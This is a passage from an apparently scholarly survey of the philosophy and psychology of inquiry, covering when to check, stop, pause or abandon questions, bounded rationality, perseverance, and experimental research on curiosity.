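If she leaves, her expected loss is about 2. Even a perfect second check could reduce that loss by no more than 2, and checking would add a loss of 10. If she had decided at the start to check twice unless she found the door open, her expected loss would have been about 20, so she would have done about as well not checking at all.

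More generally, a single check is worth making if p × d × L > c, where p is the probability that something is wrong, d is the probability that the check would catch it, L is the loss it would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. We can use this to work out how much an unlocked door would have to cost Deming before another check was worth 10:

| "Locked" readings so far | Probability that the door is unlocked | Loss above which another check pays |
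|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | about 560 |
| 1 | about 0.002 | about 5,500 |
| 2 | about 0.0002 | about 54,000 |

Each check raises the loss needed to justify another roughly tenfold. High stakes can therefore justify a second or third check, but not many more. Weatherson thought that a surgeon shouldn't look at the notes a seventeenth time, and by this calculation, checking the door a seventeenth time would be worthwhile only if leaving it unlocked meant a loss of more than five quintillion.

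The table assumes that each check is as likely as the last to catch an unlocked door. Pettigrew notes that when someone tries the same handle twice, the results are highly correlated. If an unlocked door sticks in its frame, it will probably seem locked both times. A second try is then worth even less than the table suggests, and Deming would learn more by looking at the bolt.

### When to stop

The general rule is to stop when another available action has a higher expected utility than any way of continuing. Pettigrew's examples of such actions include pursuing a different inquiry and making a sandwich. From a purely practical point of view, evidence is worth nothing if no result would change what the inquirer will do, however interesting the results might be.

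It can therefore be rational to start an inquiry and later abandon it unfinished. Pettigrew describes a detective going through a day's CCTV footage because DNA tests seemed too expensive. On learning that the tests are cheap, the detective should switch to them. There can also be reason to stop if continuing would take more time or money than before, or if the decision that depends on the inquiry comes to matter less.

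An inquiry can be worth continuing even when the next step isn't worthwhile on its own. Pettigrew compares some inquiries to a course of dental treatment in which individual procedures make things worse. Starting is still sensible if the whole course does enough good, the patient will probably finish it, and an interruption wouldn't be too harmful. Likewise, the first digit of a two-digit code may be useless without the second. Deming can safely consider one check at a time only because each check is worth less to her than the one before.

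Stopping doesn't have to be final. Sam might be 99% confident that a bottle of sriracha is in his bag when he packs it on Monday, but only 90% confident by Thursday, when he is relying on memory. On Pettigrew's account, that drop may be enough to make looking worthwhile again.

Pettigrew calls this view "totalizing", because he thinks it covers everything there is to say about when it is rational to start, continue, end or reopen an inquiry. It implies that the person who keeps returning to the stove goes wrong only because the drawbacks of checking outweigh the benefits. If checking had no drawbacks, it would always be permissible, so the view cannot account for the further fault that Friedman was looking for. The view also applies only to what people do to get answers, not to whether they may wonder about something while doing nothing about it.

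### How good a question is

People don't always inquire in order to make a decision. Alejandro Pérez Carballo has suggested that some questions are more valuable than others in a purely epistemic sense. His work belongs to a tradition that measures this value with epistemic utility functions, which score a person's credences by how well they represent the world, regardless of their usefulness. The value of a question is then how much the person expects learning the answer to improve their score.

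The Brier penalty provides a simple version. Sam's expected inaccuracy under it was p(1 − p). A complete answer would reduce the penalty to zero, so the expected gain from finding out whether a proposition is true is also p(1 − p). This gain is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, meaning the person thinks the proposition is as likely to be true as false.

This ranking can differ greatly from a practical one. Deming's credence that the door is unlocked is 0.02, so settling that question would gain her 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. Suppose she also has no idea whether the number of blades of grass on her neighbour's lawn is even. Settling that would gain her 0.25, nearly thirteen times as much. But the answer about the grass has no practical value to her, whereas a free and perfectly reliable answer about the door would be worth 20.

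Hardly anyone would accept that the question about the grass is the better one, even epistemically. Pettigrew's remedy is to give some propositions more weight than others, so that a slight improvement in someone's credences about the fundamental nature of reality can count for more than a great improvement in their credences about a lawn. This works, but the ranking now depends mostly on the weights, which the mathematics doesn't supply. If the weights depend on what a person happens to care about, the measure is no longer purely epistemic in Pérez Carballo's sense; otherwise, we need another account of why the nature of reality matters more than the lawn.

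Epistemic reasons to inquire also remain when practical ones no longer apply, because people who aren't certain of an answer can still expect more evidence to improve their credences, even if it wouldn't change what they do.

Occasionally the two kinds of value point in opposite directions. Pettigrew discusses a clock with no markings, due to Timothy Williamson. A glance tells someone where the hand is to within one hour. If it points to 2, for instance, they can rule out everything except 1, 2 and 3. Before looking, they thought all twelve positions equally likely, so a glance makes their credences more accurate in expectation. But suppose they are about to bet on whether the hour is odd or even. Two of the three remaining hours are odd, so they will bet on odd and lose, and the same thing happens wherever the hand points. To decide whether to look, they would need an exchange rate between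 accuracy and money. (This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the possible results overlap, as they did with the handkerchief.)

People who think that knowledge is what matters also have to measure the gains from inquiry. In Pettigrew's example, a detective knows that the suspect was at the crime scene. She could make that knowledge more secure or find out whether the suspect had a motive, and to choose well she has to compare the two gains.

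### Inquirers with limited time and attention

Deming could easily spend longer calculating the value of a check than it would take to walk back to the door. Theories of bounded rationality start from the fact that people have limited time, memory and attention, and that thinking uses these up. David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* applies this approach to inquiry, and a Syndicate symposium sets out his account and several criticisms of it.

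Thorstad evaluates how people inquire more than the beliefs they end up with. On his view, a way of inquiring is right if and only if it is the best option given the person's evidence. It is rational if the person also inquires that way in response to the reasons they have. "Best" counts everything of value, including knowledge, understanding and welfare. This standard is more demanding than Pettigrew's, which uses the person's own utilities, whatever they are.

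One aim of the book is to show that some apparent biases are rational. In anchoring and adjustment, people estimate a quantity by starting from a convenient value and adjusting it step by step. For example, someone estimating when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of American independence, and adjust upwards. The answer is 1789, but people who use this method tend to stop too soon, so their estimates are too close to the starting point.

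The reasoning about the door also applies to this apparent error. Suppose that each adjustment halves the error and is worth the effort only if it removes more than a year of it. The first three adjustments would remove 6.5, 3.25 and about 1.6 years. A fourth would remove only 0.8 years, so the person should stop at about 1787, still short of the correct date. This model is simplified, since real people don't know how far off they are, but it shows how a predictable bias can result from a sensible trade-off between accuracy and effort. This is one of Thorstad's defences of anchoring.

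Thorstad's other main example is the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people choose the wrong cards by the standards of deductive logic. He argues that their choices often make sense as a way of gathering information about how likely one thing is given another. He thinks that whether a shortcut is rational depends on the environment in which people use it, and he doesn't claim that people are always rational.

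In the symposium, Z Quanbeck objects that Thorstad's standard is too demanding to support this defence. If people must do whatever is best, and the welfare of every sentient creature counts, then they ought to be finding out how to do the most good rather than reading celebrity gossip. Most inquirers would then be highly irrational, however efficiently they inquired. Quanbeck proposes that we recognise several kinds of rationality, so that someone who investigates a trivial question in a reliable way can at least be *epistemically* rational.

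Thorstad replies that any theory on which people must do what they have most reason to do will be hard to follow. We could also treat rationality as a matter of degree, so that people who find good but imperfect options are still fairly rational. If the worry is that the theory demands too much sacrifice, he thinks separate kinds of rationality would make things worse. Derek Parfit ate cold meals and read philosophy while brushing his teeth, and a separate epistemic rationality might require everyone to do the same, which Thorstad would rather not do.

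That is a good reason not to base one's life on epistemic rationality, but it doesn't answer Quanbeck's objection. Showing that anchoring is an efficient way to answer a question doesn't show that the question was worth answering. Thorstad's defence works best for the methods people use once a question is through Friedman's bottleneck, and gives much less support to their choice of questions. Even treating rationality as a matter of degree won't help much if the questions people choose are far less valuable than others they could have chosen.

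Alexandra Peláez argues that investigating a conspiracy theory may be a waste of time, but that someone can still do it well or badly, depending on whether they use reliable sources and weigh the evidence against the theory. Thorstad answers that his view doesn't rule out this sort of assessment. He denies only that we have adequate reason to believe there is a separate, epistemic sense in which people ought to inquire.

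Jeremy Shipley is concerned with what happens to belief when an inquiry ends because continuing would be too burdensome. Herbert Simon, a founder of the study of bounded rationality, held that a belief is rational if it results from a rational process of inquiry. Combined with Thorstad's view, this would let people have rational beliefs on little evidence whenever gathering more was too burdensome. Thorstad avoids this problem by treating rational belief and rational inquiry as separate matters. Shipley agrees that only evidence can be a reason to believe, but suggests that practical considerations may affect how much evidence is enough. Thorstad regards this suggestion as compatible with his view, though he notes that critics have raised many objections to it.

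### Cluttering the mind

Thorstad considers it a merit of his account that it prohibits trivial inquiries, such as counting blades of grass. Gilbert Harman anticipated this idea in 1986, when he advised that one shouldn't "clutter one's mind with trivialities". Harman was arguing against the view that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. If it is raining, it follows that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and endlessly many similar claims follow too. Nobody has the mental resources to believe them all, and there would be no point in trying.

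*In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022) examines a more precise version that Friedman published in 2018. A subject is *junk* for a person at a given time if having beliefs or knowledge about it would serve none of their interests. According to Friedman's principle, people must not have beliefs about junk, even if they have excellent evidence for them. Friedman concludes that either evidence alone can never justify a belief, or it can, but a person's interests will regularly override the evidence. Both options make epistemology "interest-driven".

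Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reject the principle. They first set aside the reading on which merely *having* a junk belief is a fault, since someone who moves house and still remembers that a burner on their old stove ran hot has done nothing wrong. The more plausible reading forbids *forming* junk beliefs, but it has a counterexample too. Suppose you have good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains your neighbour will take an umbrella to work. You have no interest in whether they will, but the question crosses your mind while you are walking the dog. Surely you may accept the obvious answer, even though the principle forbids it.

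A defender of the principle could say that asking a question automatically gives a person an interest in the answer, so the belief about the umbrella isn't junk. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues reply that practical interests would then no longer restrict what people may believe, because they could escape the ban on any belief by asking about it. Giving the principle wide scope doesn't help either. A person could then comply by coming to care about the umbrella, which is a strange thing to require of an inquirer.

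They conclude that if there is a norm against clutter, it applies earlier, to asking or considering junk questions. You may have made a mistake by letting the umbrella distract you, but once you were considering the question, there was nothing wrong with answering it. They also imagine that directions to hidden money are scattered through a book of bird trivia. Someone who reads the book to find the money will pick up facts about birds that they have no use for. Friedman's principle forbids them to believe these facts. Under the alternative norm, they may believe them but ought not to stop to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers.

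Considering the effort involved supports this verdict. When the answer is obvious, believing it takes almost no effort, so refusing to believe it gains nothing. The effort lies in attending to the question, which is what the alternative norm restricts. Under that norm, the evidence still determines which answer to accept, so the norm doesn't support an interest-driven theory of belief.

The norm is meant to be mild. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues distinguish what a person *ought* to do from what they *must* do. Someone with a meeting at ten ought to arrive a little early, but isn't late if they arrive on the hour. Likewise, asking a junk question is a fault but perhaps not a violation. The norm also doesn't cover every distraction. An inquirer who breaks off urgent work to consider a question that matters to them has chosen a bad time, but hasn't misjudged what is worth asking.

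How much the norm forbids depends on what counts as an interest. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues accept that curiosity can give someone an interest in an answer for its own sake, so the walker on the waterfront did nothing wrong by wondering about "S.S." before there was a boat to name. The norm would then forbid only questions that people consider without caring about the answer, such as one raised by a tiresome neighbour. But on Friedman's account, anyone who asks a question in thought already wants, at least loosely, to know the answer. If wanting to know, even loosely, counts as an interest, nobody asks themselves a junk question, and the new norm is as harmless as the defender's version of the old one.

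## Giving up a question that has no answer yet

People who stop working on a question may still be asking it. Suppose a linguist has spent ten years trying to find out which language an undeciphered script records. If she puts her notes away until an excavation finishes, she is only pausing, because she still plans to find the answer. If she moves to another project for good, she has ended her active inquiry, though she may still wonder about the script. If she also stops wondering about it, the question is no longer on her research agenda.

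A pause makes sense if the question will be easier to answer later, for example because there will be more inscriptions, and if the answer will still be worth having then. Someone who pauses for years without knowing what they are waiting for has probably given up without deciding to. Ending active inquiry can be a mistake if the project was still the best use of Ines's time, or if other people were relying on her. It is harder to see how ceasing to wonder could be irrational, but it might be under Whitcomb and Millson's resolution norm. If Ines still wonders which language the carvers spoke, and knows that they wrote in the language they spoke, she can't sensibly lose interest in which language the script records.

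Friedman calls an inquiry "frustrated" when the inquirer comes to think she is unlikely to answer the question within a reasonable time. In Friedman's example, a detective wants to know how a thief escaped from a building. Her team has followed every lead, and she can't think of anything else to try. Further searching looks pointless, but she does nothing wrong by staying curious.

### Grounds for dropping a question

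Ines might discover that the signs are only decoration and record no language. Her question would then presuppose something false, and she should stop wondering about it as well as working on it. Physicists once had to drop a question for this reason. In 1887, Michelson and Morley tried to measure the earth's speed through the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. As Raleigh recounts in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, their experiment eventually led physicists to abandon the idea of the ether.

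Friedman thinks some vague questions may be similar. Someone who believes there is no fact of the matter about whether Thomas Jefferson was tall shouldn't wonder whether he was. She finds the case less clear if vagueness is just a kind of ignorance, since there would then be an answer that nobody knows.

The time, money and effort that active inquiry takes are a reason to end it, but seldom a reason to stop wondering, since wondering on the train takes Ines almost no effort. They also don't entitle her to close the question by picking an answer. Archer holds that practical considerations can be reasons to be agnostic but not reasons to believe. Archer has felt practical pressure to believe. While an evangelical pastor in Trinidad and Tobago, Archer became agnostic about God, and lost the ministry and many friends when this became public.

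Loss of interest differs from the other grounds because it need not be a response to anything. Friedman compares open questions to beliefs, some of which people lose almost at once, for instance by forgetting them. Nobody would ask the walker on the waterfront to justify forgetting about "S.S." People also change their goals without having failed at anything, and Paul and Morton remark in *Believing in Others* that we often simply change our minds about what to strive for.

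But losing interest doesn't always remove a person's reason to continue. Steglich-Petersen argues in *An Instrumentalist Unification of Zetetic and Epistemic Reasons* that people who have reason to figure out a question have reason to take the means to do so. If curiosity was Ines's only reason to decipher the script, she has no reason to keep studying inscriptions once her curiosity fades. A doctor who gets bored with a patient's symptoms still has reason to investigate them, because that reason never depended on curiosity. So people don't need to justify losing interest, but losing it justifies stopping only if interest was their reason for doing the work.

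### Questions that seem unanswerable

Archer (2019), in *Agnosticism, Inquiry, and Unanswerable Questions*, describes someone who is agnostic about a question because their evidence is too weak to answer it, and who decides not to inquire because they believe nobody can answer it. Archer argues that such a person could exist and would do nothing epistemically wrong. This person is another settled agnostic, the hardest case for Friedman's account of suspending judgment.

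Friedman's example of the stalled detective shows that people *may* stay curious about a question they don't expect to answer, but not that Archer's agnostic, who has chosen not to inquire, must still have some faint interest in the answer. That dispute matters for what suspending judgment is, but both views allow people to stop working on a question that seems hopeless.

Friedman claims that one may stay curious about how often Henry VIII ate custard while knowing that one will never find out. This is plausible if curiosity is a desire, because people can want things they know they can't have. It is also plausible if wondering aims at something more modest than knowledge. In *Incomplete Ignorance*, Haas and Vogt propose that people who ask questions want to learn more, which they distinguish from wanting knowledge, and that questions call for an improvement in one's state of mind. Someone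 wondering about the custard could make progress by learning how common the dish was at court. Haziza notes that Archer and Falbo say much the same about inquiry.

Wondering about the custard with no hope of even this much progress would be idle and might waste time. But it would be irrational only if wondering, like intending to find the answer, committed a person to finding it.

People are often wrong about which questions are unanswerable. The philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but scientists later did. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, publicly dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. Leo Szilard read about this in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

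Nicholas Rescher has argued that we can never identify a particular scientific question that will remain unanswered forever, because future science will use concepts nobody has thought of. Raleigh finds this fairly plausible but notices that Rescher contradicted himself by adding that science will never settle whether any scientific questions are unanswerable, which seems to identify one.

Raleigh uses this slip to prove something about the limits of knowledge. Let U be the question "Is there a particular empirical question that we can identify as one that nobody will ever answer?" Here "nobody" and "we" cover every actual knower, past, present and future, including any aliens.

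1. U is itself a particular empirical question.
2. Suppose we know that nobody will ever answer U.
3. Then we have identified a particular empirical question that nobody will ever answer, namely U.
4. So we know that the answer to U is "yes", which means that somebody has answered U. This contradicts step 2.

So even if nobody ever answers U, nobody can know that it will never be answered. The proof assumes that U is a genuine question. Raleigh allows that future science could show that it isn't, but thinks this unlikely.

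Inquirers don't need to know nearly this much before giving up. Ines may stop if she has good reason to think that *she* won't decipher the script, perhaps because too few inscriptions survive. She doesn't have to show that nobody else ever will, and the poor record of such predictions suggests that she shouldn't try.

### Reconsidering an intention to find out

On the intention account, inquiring into a question involves intending to answer it, so Ines can end her inquiry by dropping that intention. Daniel Friedman, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, holds that intentions are subject to rational pressures towards consistency, means-end coherence and stability.

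Consistency requires that people be able to carry out all their plans together. Ines can't sensibly plan to spend next year both at an excavation abroad and teaching at home. The same requirement seems to count against plans a person believes they can't carry out at all. If Ines becomes convinced that the surviving inscriptions are too few for anyone to decipher, she should give up her intention to find the answer, though she may still wish she knew it.

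Means-end coherence applies to people who keep a plan but never act on it. Suppose Ines intends to decipher a script. She believes that she can't do so without learning Hurrian, an ancient language of the Near East, and that she will never learn it unless she decides to. Means-end coherence requires her either to intend to learn Hurrian or to give up her intention to decipher the script.

Stability is a pressure against constantly revising one's intentions. If Ines reconsidered her project every morning, she would get little done, and her colleagues couldn't plan around her. This makes it reasonable to leave the decision alone after a bad week, but not after a major discovery, the failure of her main method, or the end of a grant. Once she has good reason to reconsider, stability should count for much less. If she then sees that another project is clearly better, her earlier intention to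 finish this one is only a weak reason to continue.

After ten years without an answer, Ines should probably reconsider, especially if she expected to have one by now, but that doesn't necessarily mean she should stop. Under the norms for intentions, she should keep her plans coherent and not abandon them lightly, but those norms don't specify how likely success has to be for the work to be worth continuing. Whether it is worth continuing depends on the value of the answer, what else she could be doing, and what ten years of failure show about her chances.

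### How much discouragement to discount

King (2014) describes intellectual perseverance as a virtue opposed to two vices, irresolution and intransigence. People with this virtue continue their intellectual work for an appropriate amount of time despite obstacles. To know how long that is, they have to decide what they can infer from the obstacles.

In *Grit* (2018), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that this decision is central to perseverance, or "grit". They propose that people often give up because they have lost confidence that they will succeed if they keep trying. In an early draft (Paul and Morton 2016), they contrast this with the popular idea that perseverance is like a muscle. After yet another journal rejects their paper, someone may still have plenty of willpower but take the rejection as strong evidence that they lack the necessary ability. Morton and Paul argue that gritty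 people need stronger evidence before they lower their expectations, and that this can be rational as long as their response is epistemically permissible.

A simple calculation shows how much room this might leave. Suppose Ines originally thought there was an even chance that her methods could decipher the script. She also thought that if they could, each year of work would have a 10% chance of success. The probability of ten failures in a row would then be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, if her methods can work, and 1 if they can't. By Bayes's theorem, her confidence that they can work should now be

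(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5) ≈ 0.26.

If she had estimated the yearly chance of success at only 3%, ten years of failure would have been likely even with good methods, and her confidence should still be about 0.42. The failures are therefore weaker evidence against a project she expected to be slow. If both estimates were reasonable, she may be permitted to use the more encouraging one, but her confidence has to fall on either. This is only a rough model of Morton and Paul's view, which doesn't depend on these numbers.

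*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul have trouble reconciling how a person deliberates before and after committing to a goal. Suppose Ines relied on the 10% estimate when she chose the project, and adopted the 3% estimate only after failing for several years. She may have learned that the problem is harder than it looked. But if the only change is that she is now committed, it is unclear why the same failures should count for less than they would have when she was choosing. A person could guard against this by deciding at the start how slow progress would have to be to count as a bad sign.

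Ines may not need to discount the evidence. Rioux (2021), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, argues that people can also persevere because they hope to bring something about through their own efforts. This kind of hope affects what they attend to and makes them more willing to take risks. Ines could accept that her confidence should be 0.26 and still consider the work worth doing. *Of Hopes and Hinges* defends a related idea from Charles Peirce, that it can be reasonable to act on the hope that something is true even when believing it would be unjustified. Hope seems a safer basis for a long inquiry than confidence that has to survive repeated failure. But it doesn't reduce the risk, so she still has to consider what she is giving up to continue.

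Persevering is different from making the sunk-cost mistake, which is treating past effort as a reason in itself to continue. Someone who admits that they have almost no chance of success, but continues because stopping would waste ten years, makes this mistake without being overconfident. Ines's ten years are gone whether or not she continues, so they matter to her decision only through what they have left her with, such as a catalogue of signs, a list of failed hypotheses, and skills that a beginner would lack. These may make success more likely or the remaining work easier. She could ask whether someone who had the same skills and materials, but hadn't spent ten years getting them, would have good reason to take up the problem now.

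The two can be hard to tell apart, because not wanting to have wasted ten years can also make a person read the evidence too favourably.

### Pursuing a theory one does not believe

Ines can also give up a theory without giving up the question. If she has been assuming that the script records a relative of Hurrian and now doubts it, she could try another language, though her doubts don't oblige her to drop the Hurrian theory.

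Fleisher (2022) argues in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* that inquirers can sometimes rationally pursue a theory that the available evidence doesn't favour over its rivals, because it is testable, comes with a useful analogy, or suggests new experiments. None of these features has to be evidence that the theory is true. If the Hurrian theory predicts which signs should appear at the ends of words, Ines can check this quickly and will learn something about the script whether or not the prediction holds. A more likely theory that makes no such predictions may be a worse place to start.

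Fleisher, in *Intellectual Courage and Inquisitive Reasons*, discusses Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's research on stomach ulcers. When they began, the consensus was that too much stomach acid, often because of stress, was the main cause of ulcers. Marshall and Warren favoured a bacterial explanation that researchers had largely abandoned in the 1950s. Marshall drank a broth of the bacteria to show that they cause stomach infections, and the two later won a Nobel Prize.

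Their success doesn't by itself show that they were right to pursue the theory, since a reckless gamble can also succeed. On Fleisher's account, courageous researchers, unlike reckless ones, are sensitive to inquisitive reasons, which are reasons concerned with successful inquiry. These include a theory's promise and the benefits to a field of dividing its work well. If nearly everyone is studying stomach acid, one more researcher on acid may add little, while one studying bacteria could discover something that everyone else would miss. A researcher can recognise this without believing that bacteria are the more likely cause.

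The same reasoning can support giving up a question. If a dozen capable linguists start testing the Hurrian theory, Ines's work on it may no longer add much, even if she now thinks the theory is probably true.

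## How well curiosity guides inquiry

Few people estimate what an answer would be worth before they look for it, or check how many others are already working on the question. Mostly they look into whatever makes them curious. This could still be a sensible policy, because curiosity might direct them to questions worth answering and help them remember what they find out. Whether it does depends on what makes people curious.

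### When curiosity rises and fades

Loewenstein's *The psychology of curiosity* (1994), the most influential psychological account, describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in their knowledge. The account is meant to explain why curiosity is intense and short-lived, why people act on it impulsively, and why satisfying it so often disappoints.

*The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) compares a later version of the model with six other theories. In this version, curiosity about a question is proportional to w × H, where H is the person's uncertainty about the answer and w is how much attention or importance they give the matter. Learning about a subject tends to lower H but raise w. A beginner is very uncertain which planet is the hottest but barely notices this gap in their knowledge. Someone who has narrowed it down to Venus or Mercury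 is less uncertain but much more aware of the gap, so they are more curious. Once they know it is Venus, H is zero and their curiosity ends.

The main alternative, the learning-progress model, began as a way to get robots and other artificial agents to explore efficiently. On this model, curiosity follows the rate at which a person is improving, regardless of how much they already know. Someone whose success rate at a task has just gone from 50% to 80% should want to continue, while someone stuck at 50% should lose interest.

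| Situation | Information gap | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner who hasn't noticed what is missing | Low curiosity | Low, unless the first attempts bring quick gains |
| Someone who knows part of the subject | High | High while they are improving |
| Someone who has mastered it | Low | Low |
| Someone trying to predict random events | Can stay high, because the uncertainty never goes away | Fades, because they never improve |

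The case in the last row is known as the noisy TV problem. An agent that seeks out whatever it can only half predict will never stop watching a screen that flickers at random between black and white, whereas an agent that monitors its own progress will eventually leave because its predictions aren't improving.

Both models can explain why curiosity often peaks at a middling level of knowledge, but Ten and colleagues point out that following this preference isn't always the best way to learn. It works well for tasks that people learn slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. But if the first hour of practice brings the largest gain and each later hour brings less, a learner should, other things being equal, choose whatever they know least about.

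### Experiments with trivia questions

*The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on the information gap. Nineteen students at the California Institute of Technology lay in a brain scanner and read 40 trivia questions, such as "What instrument was invented to sound like a human singing?" (the violin). They silently guessed each answer, rated their curiosity and their confidence in the guess, and then saw the answer.

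Curiosity was highest when students were about 50% confident. If P is confidence, from 0 to 1, and we measure curiosity in standard deviations from each student's own average, the curve that best fits the ratings is:

curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39P + 4.77P(1 − P)

This comes to about −0.5 for a student with no confidence in their guess, 0.5 for one who is 50% confident, and −0.9 for one who is certain.

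P(1 − P) is also the expected gain in accuracy, under the Brier penalty, from finding out whether one's guess is right. Curiosity might therefore be a good measure of a question's epistemic value if the students were going to find out only that, but they were about to learn the answer itself. Suppose one student is torn between two equally likely answers and another between ten. Adding up p(1 − p) over all the possible answers gives an expected gain of 0.5 for the first student and 0.9 for the second. Although the second has more to learn, the curve predicts that they will be less curious, at 0.1 standard deviations below their average, while the first will be 0.5 above theirs. This needn't be a mistake, since people may find it harder to retain facts about subjects they know little about.

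Curiosity does seem to go with better memory. In a second experiment, 12 students returned 11 to 16 days after answering the questions. Among the answers they had originally guessed wrong, they remembered more of those they had been curious about, and the difference between high and low curiosity was large (about 1.1 standard deviations). But the sample was very small and the experiment didn't manipulate curiosity, so the questions that made students curious may simply have had more memorable answers. *The Role of Interest in Memory for Trivia Questions* (Fastrich, 2017) makes this more likely. Participants rated their interest before and after they saw each answer, and took a memory test a week later. Interest beforehand predicted memory mostly because it predicted interest in the answer.

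The brain scans showed more activity in the caudate, a region involved in anticipating rewards, when students read questions that made them curious. Because this might only have reflected greater attention, Kang and colleagues also tested whether people would give something up for an answer. Ten students had 25 tokens to spend on the answers to 50 questions, and another 20 had to wait up to 25 seconds for each answer they wanted. The more curious students were about a question, the more likely they were to spend tokens or wait for the answer.

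### Effort and impossible tasks

If curiosity follows expected learning, it should fall when an answer is hard to get. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 419 people. In the first, participants had to press a key 15 or 60 times to see the answer to a trivia question. On a scale from 1 to 7, their curiosity averaged 3.53 when the answer took 15 presses and 3.56 when it took 60. In the third, they saw the answer only if they solved a word puzzle within nine seconds. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they tried and 42% of the hard ones, but among those who had to attempt every puzzle, curiosity was again almost identical (4.18 and 4.17).

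Effort did affect what people chose to do. When they could skip the puzzle, they attempted about nine out of ten easy ones and eight out of ten hard ones. Liquin tentatively suggests that curiosity responds to how much people would learn from the answer, not to how likely they are to get it. The easy and hard puzzles differed by only seconds of effort, and ten years of work on a script might well dampen someone's curiosity. But the results fit Friedman's distinction between opening a question and starting to work on it. People seem to weigh effort mainly when deciding whether to start work, which is when effort matters.

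It would be more worrying if curiosity kept people working on questions they could never answer. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people guess what cartoon monsters liked to eat. In three of the four families of monsters, a monster's appearance predicted its favourite food, by rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random. After practising with each family, people played 250 rounds with whichever families they chose.

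Their choices depended both on how often they had been answering correctly and on whether they had recently improved. Some people were drawn mainly to families where they made many mistakes, and others mainly to families where they were making progress. Of those drawn to progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn to mistakes, who spent more of their time on the random family. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found a similar sensitivity to progress in 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*).

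Half of the adults were told to learn as much as they could for a test. They learned more on average than those without this goal, but spent 37% of their rounds on the random family, compared with 23% for the others. So a deliberate aim can lead people into hopeless inquiries that they might have avoided by following their inclinations. However, the experimenters inferred people's motives from their choices and didn't measure how curious they felt at each point.

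### Whether curiosity follows usefulness

A question can be answerable and still not be worth answering. According to a theory from Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths, curiosity should take account of this. They define the value of a person's knowledge as

V = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

where each p is the probability of encountering a certain thing in future and c is the person's confidence that they could respond to it correctly. People should be most curious about whatever would raise V fastest, so a small improvement on something they meet every day can be worth more than a large improvement on something they will never see again.

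There is some evidence that people are more curious about what they think is useful. Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo (2022), in *If it's important, then I'm curious*, found that people became more curious about a scientific topic when they came to see it as more useful. In one study, as reported in *The Psychologist*, 300 people each rated ten science questions and were more curious about those whose answers they thought would benefit them or society. These findings concern only *perceived* usefulness, and someone with mistaken ideas about what is useful will be curious about the wrong things.

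A larger study had mixed results. In *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, Frede, Bardach and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 501 and 511 people. Participants took a test on elephant conservation in Botswana, then chose whether to read or skip each of six chapters on it. Before each choice, half of them saw how much they already knew about that chapter, as a figure of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. For chapters where people knew 33%, seeing the figure roughly tripled the odds of reading in the first experiment and raised them about eightfold in the second. For chapters where they knew 100%, seeing it cut the odds by more than three-quarters.

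In the second experiment, everyone also knew that they would take the test again at the end, which made the chapters more useful. Frede and colleagues expected this to make people who saw a score of 0% keener to read than those who didn't see their scores, but found no significant difference. Very few people had scored zero, so the experiment couldn't settle the matter. The main analyses also left out more than half of the participants, who had read either every chapter or none. In both experiments, more people read all six chapters when they didn't see their scores, so the scores may have made people more selective about what they read rather than more curious overall.

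Curiosity is better evidence that a question interests a person than that they need the answer. People want a great deal of information that they don't expect to use. *The demand for and avoidance of information* explains this by treating curiosity as a basic desire to fill whatever gaps in their knowledge have caught their attention. But Frede and colleagues note that many people choose not to learn their HIV status even when a test is free. They might be both curious and afraid, like someone facing Friedman's deadly box, but in that case their curiosity isn't enough to make them ask a question that matters.

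### Curiosity about trivial truths

One might reply that interest is enough to make a question worth pursuing. Ernest Sosa imagines someone at the beach who scoops up a handful of sand and counts the grains. Hardly anyone thinks the resulting knowledge is worth much, but it might be worth more if the person had really wanted to know the number. Alvin Goldman has suggested that what matters epistemically is having true beliefs on topics of interest, which would explain why nobody ought to memorise phone books. Jonathan Kvanvig, by contrast, holds that every truth has some value, because an ideal knower would know everything. On his view, knowing the number of grains seems worthless only because people with limited time have better things to learn.

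The value of a true belief can't depend on the believer being curious about the matter at the time, because people normally stop being curious once they have the answer, so the belief would lose its value as soon as they acquired it. It would be better to say that an answer is worth having if the person was curious beforehand. But curiosity isn't necessary, since someone who happens to smell gas in the kitchen has learned something well worth knowing even if they weren't wondering whether there was a leak.

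It is harder to say whether curiosity is *sufficient*. If being curious about the sand makes the number worth knowing, curiosity can never be misplaced, because it creates the value that would justify it. That doesn't fit well with the disappointment Loewenstein describes. People who have spent an evening finding out what became of a minor television actor often feel that the answer wasn't worth it. They seem to mean that their curiosity made the question look better than it was, since they don't usually deny having been curious.

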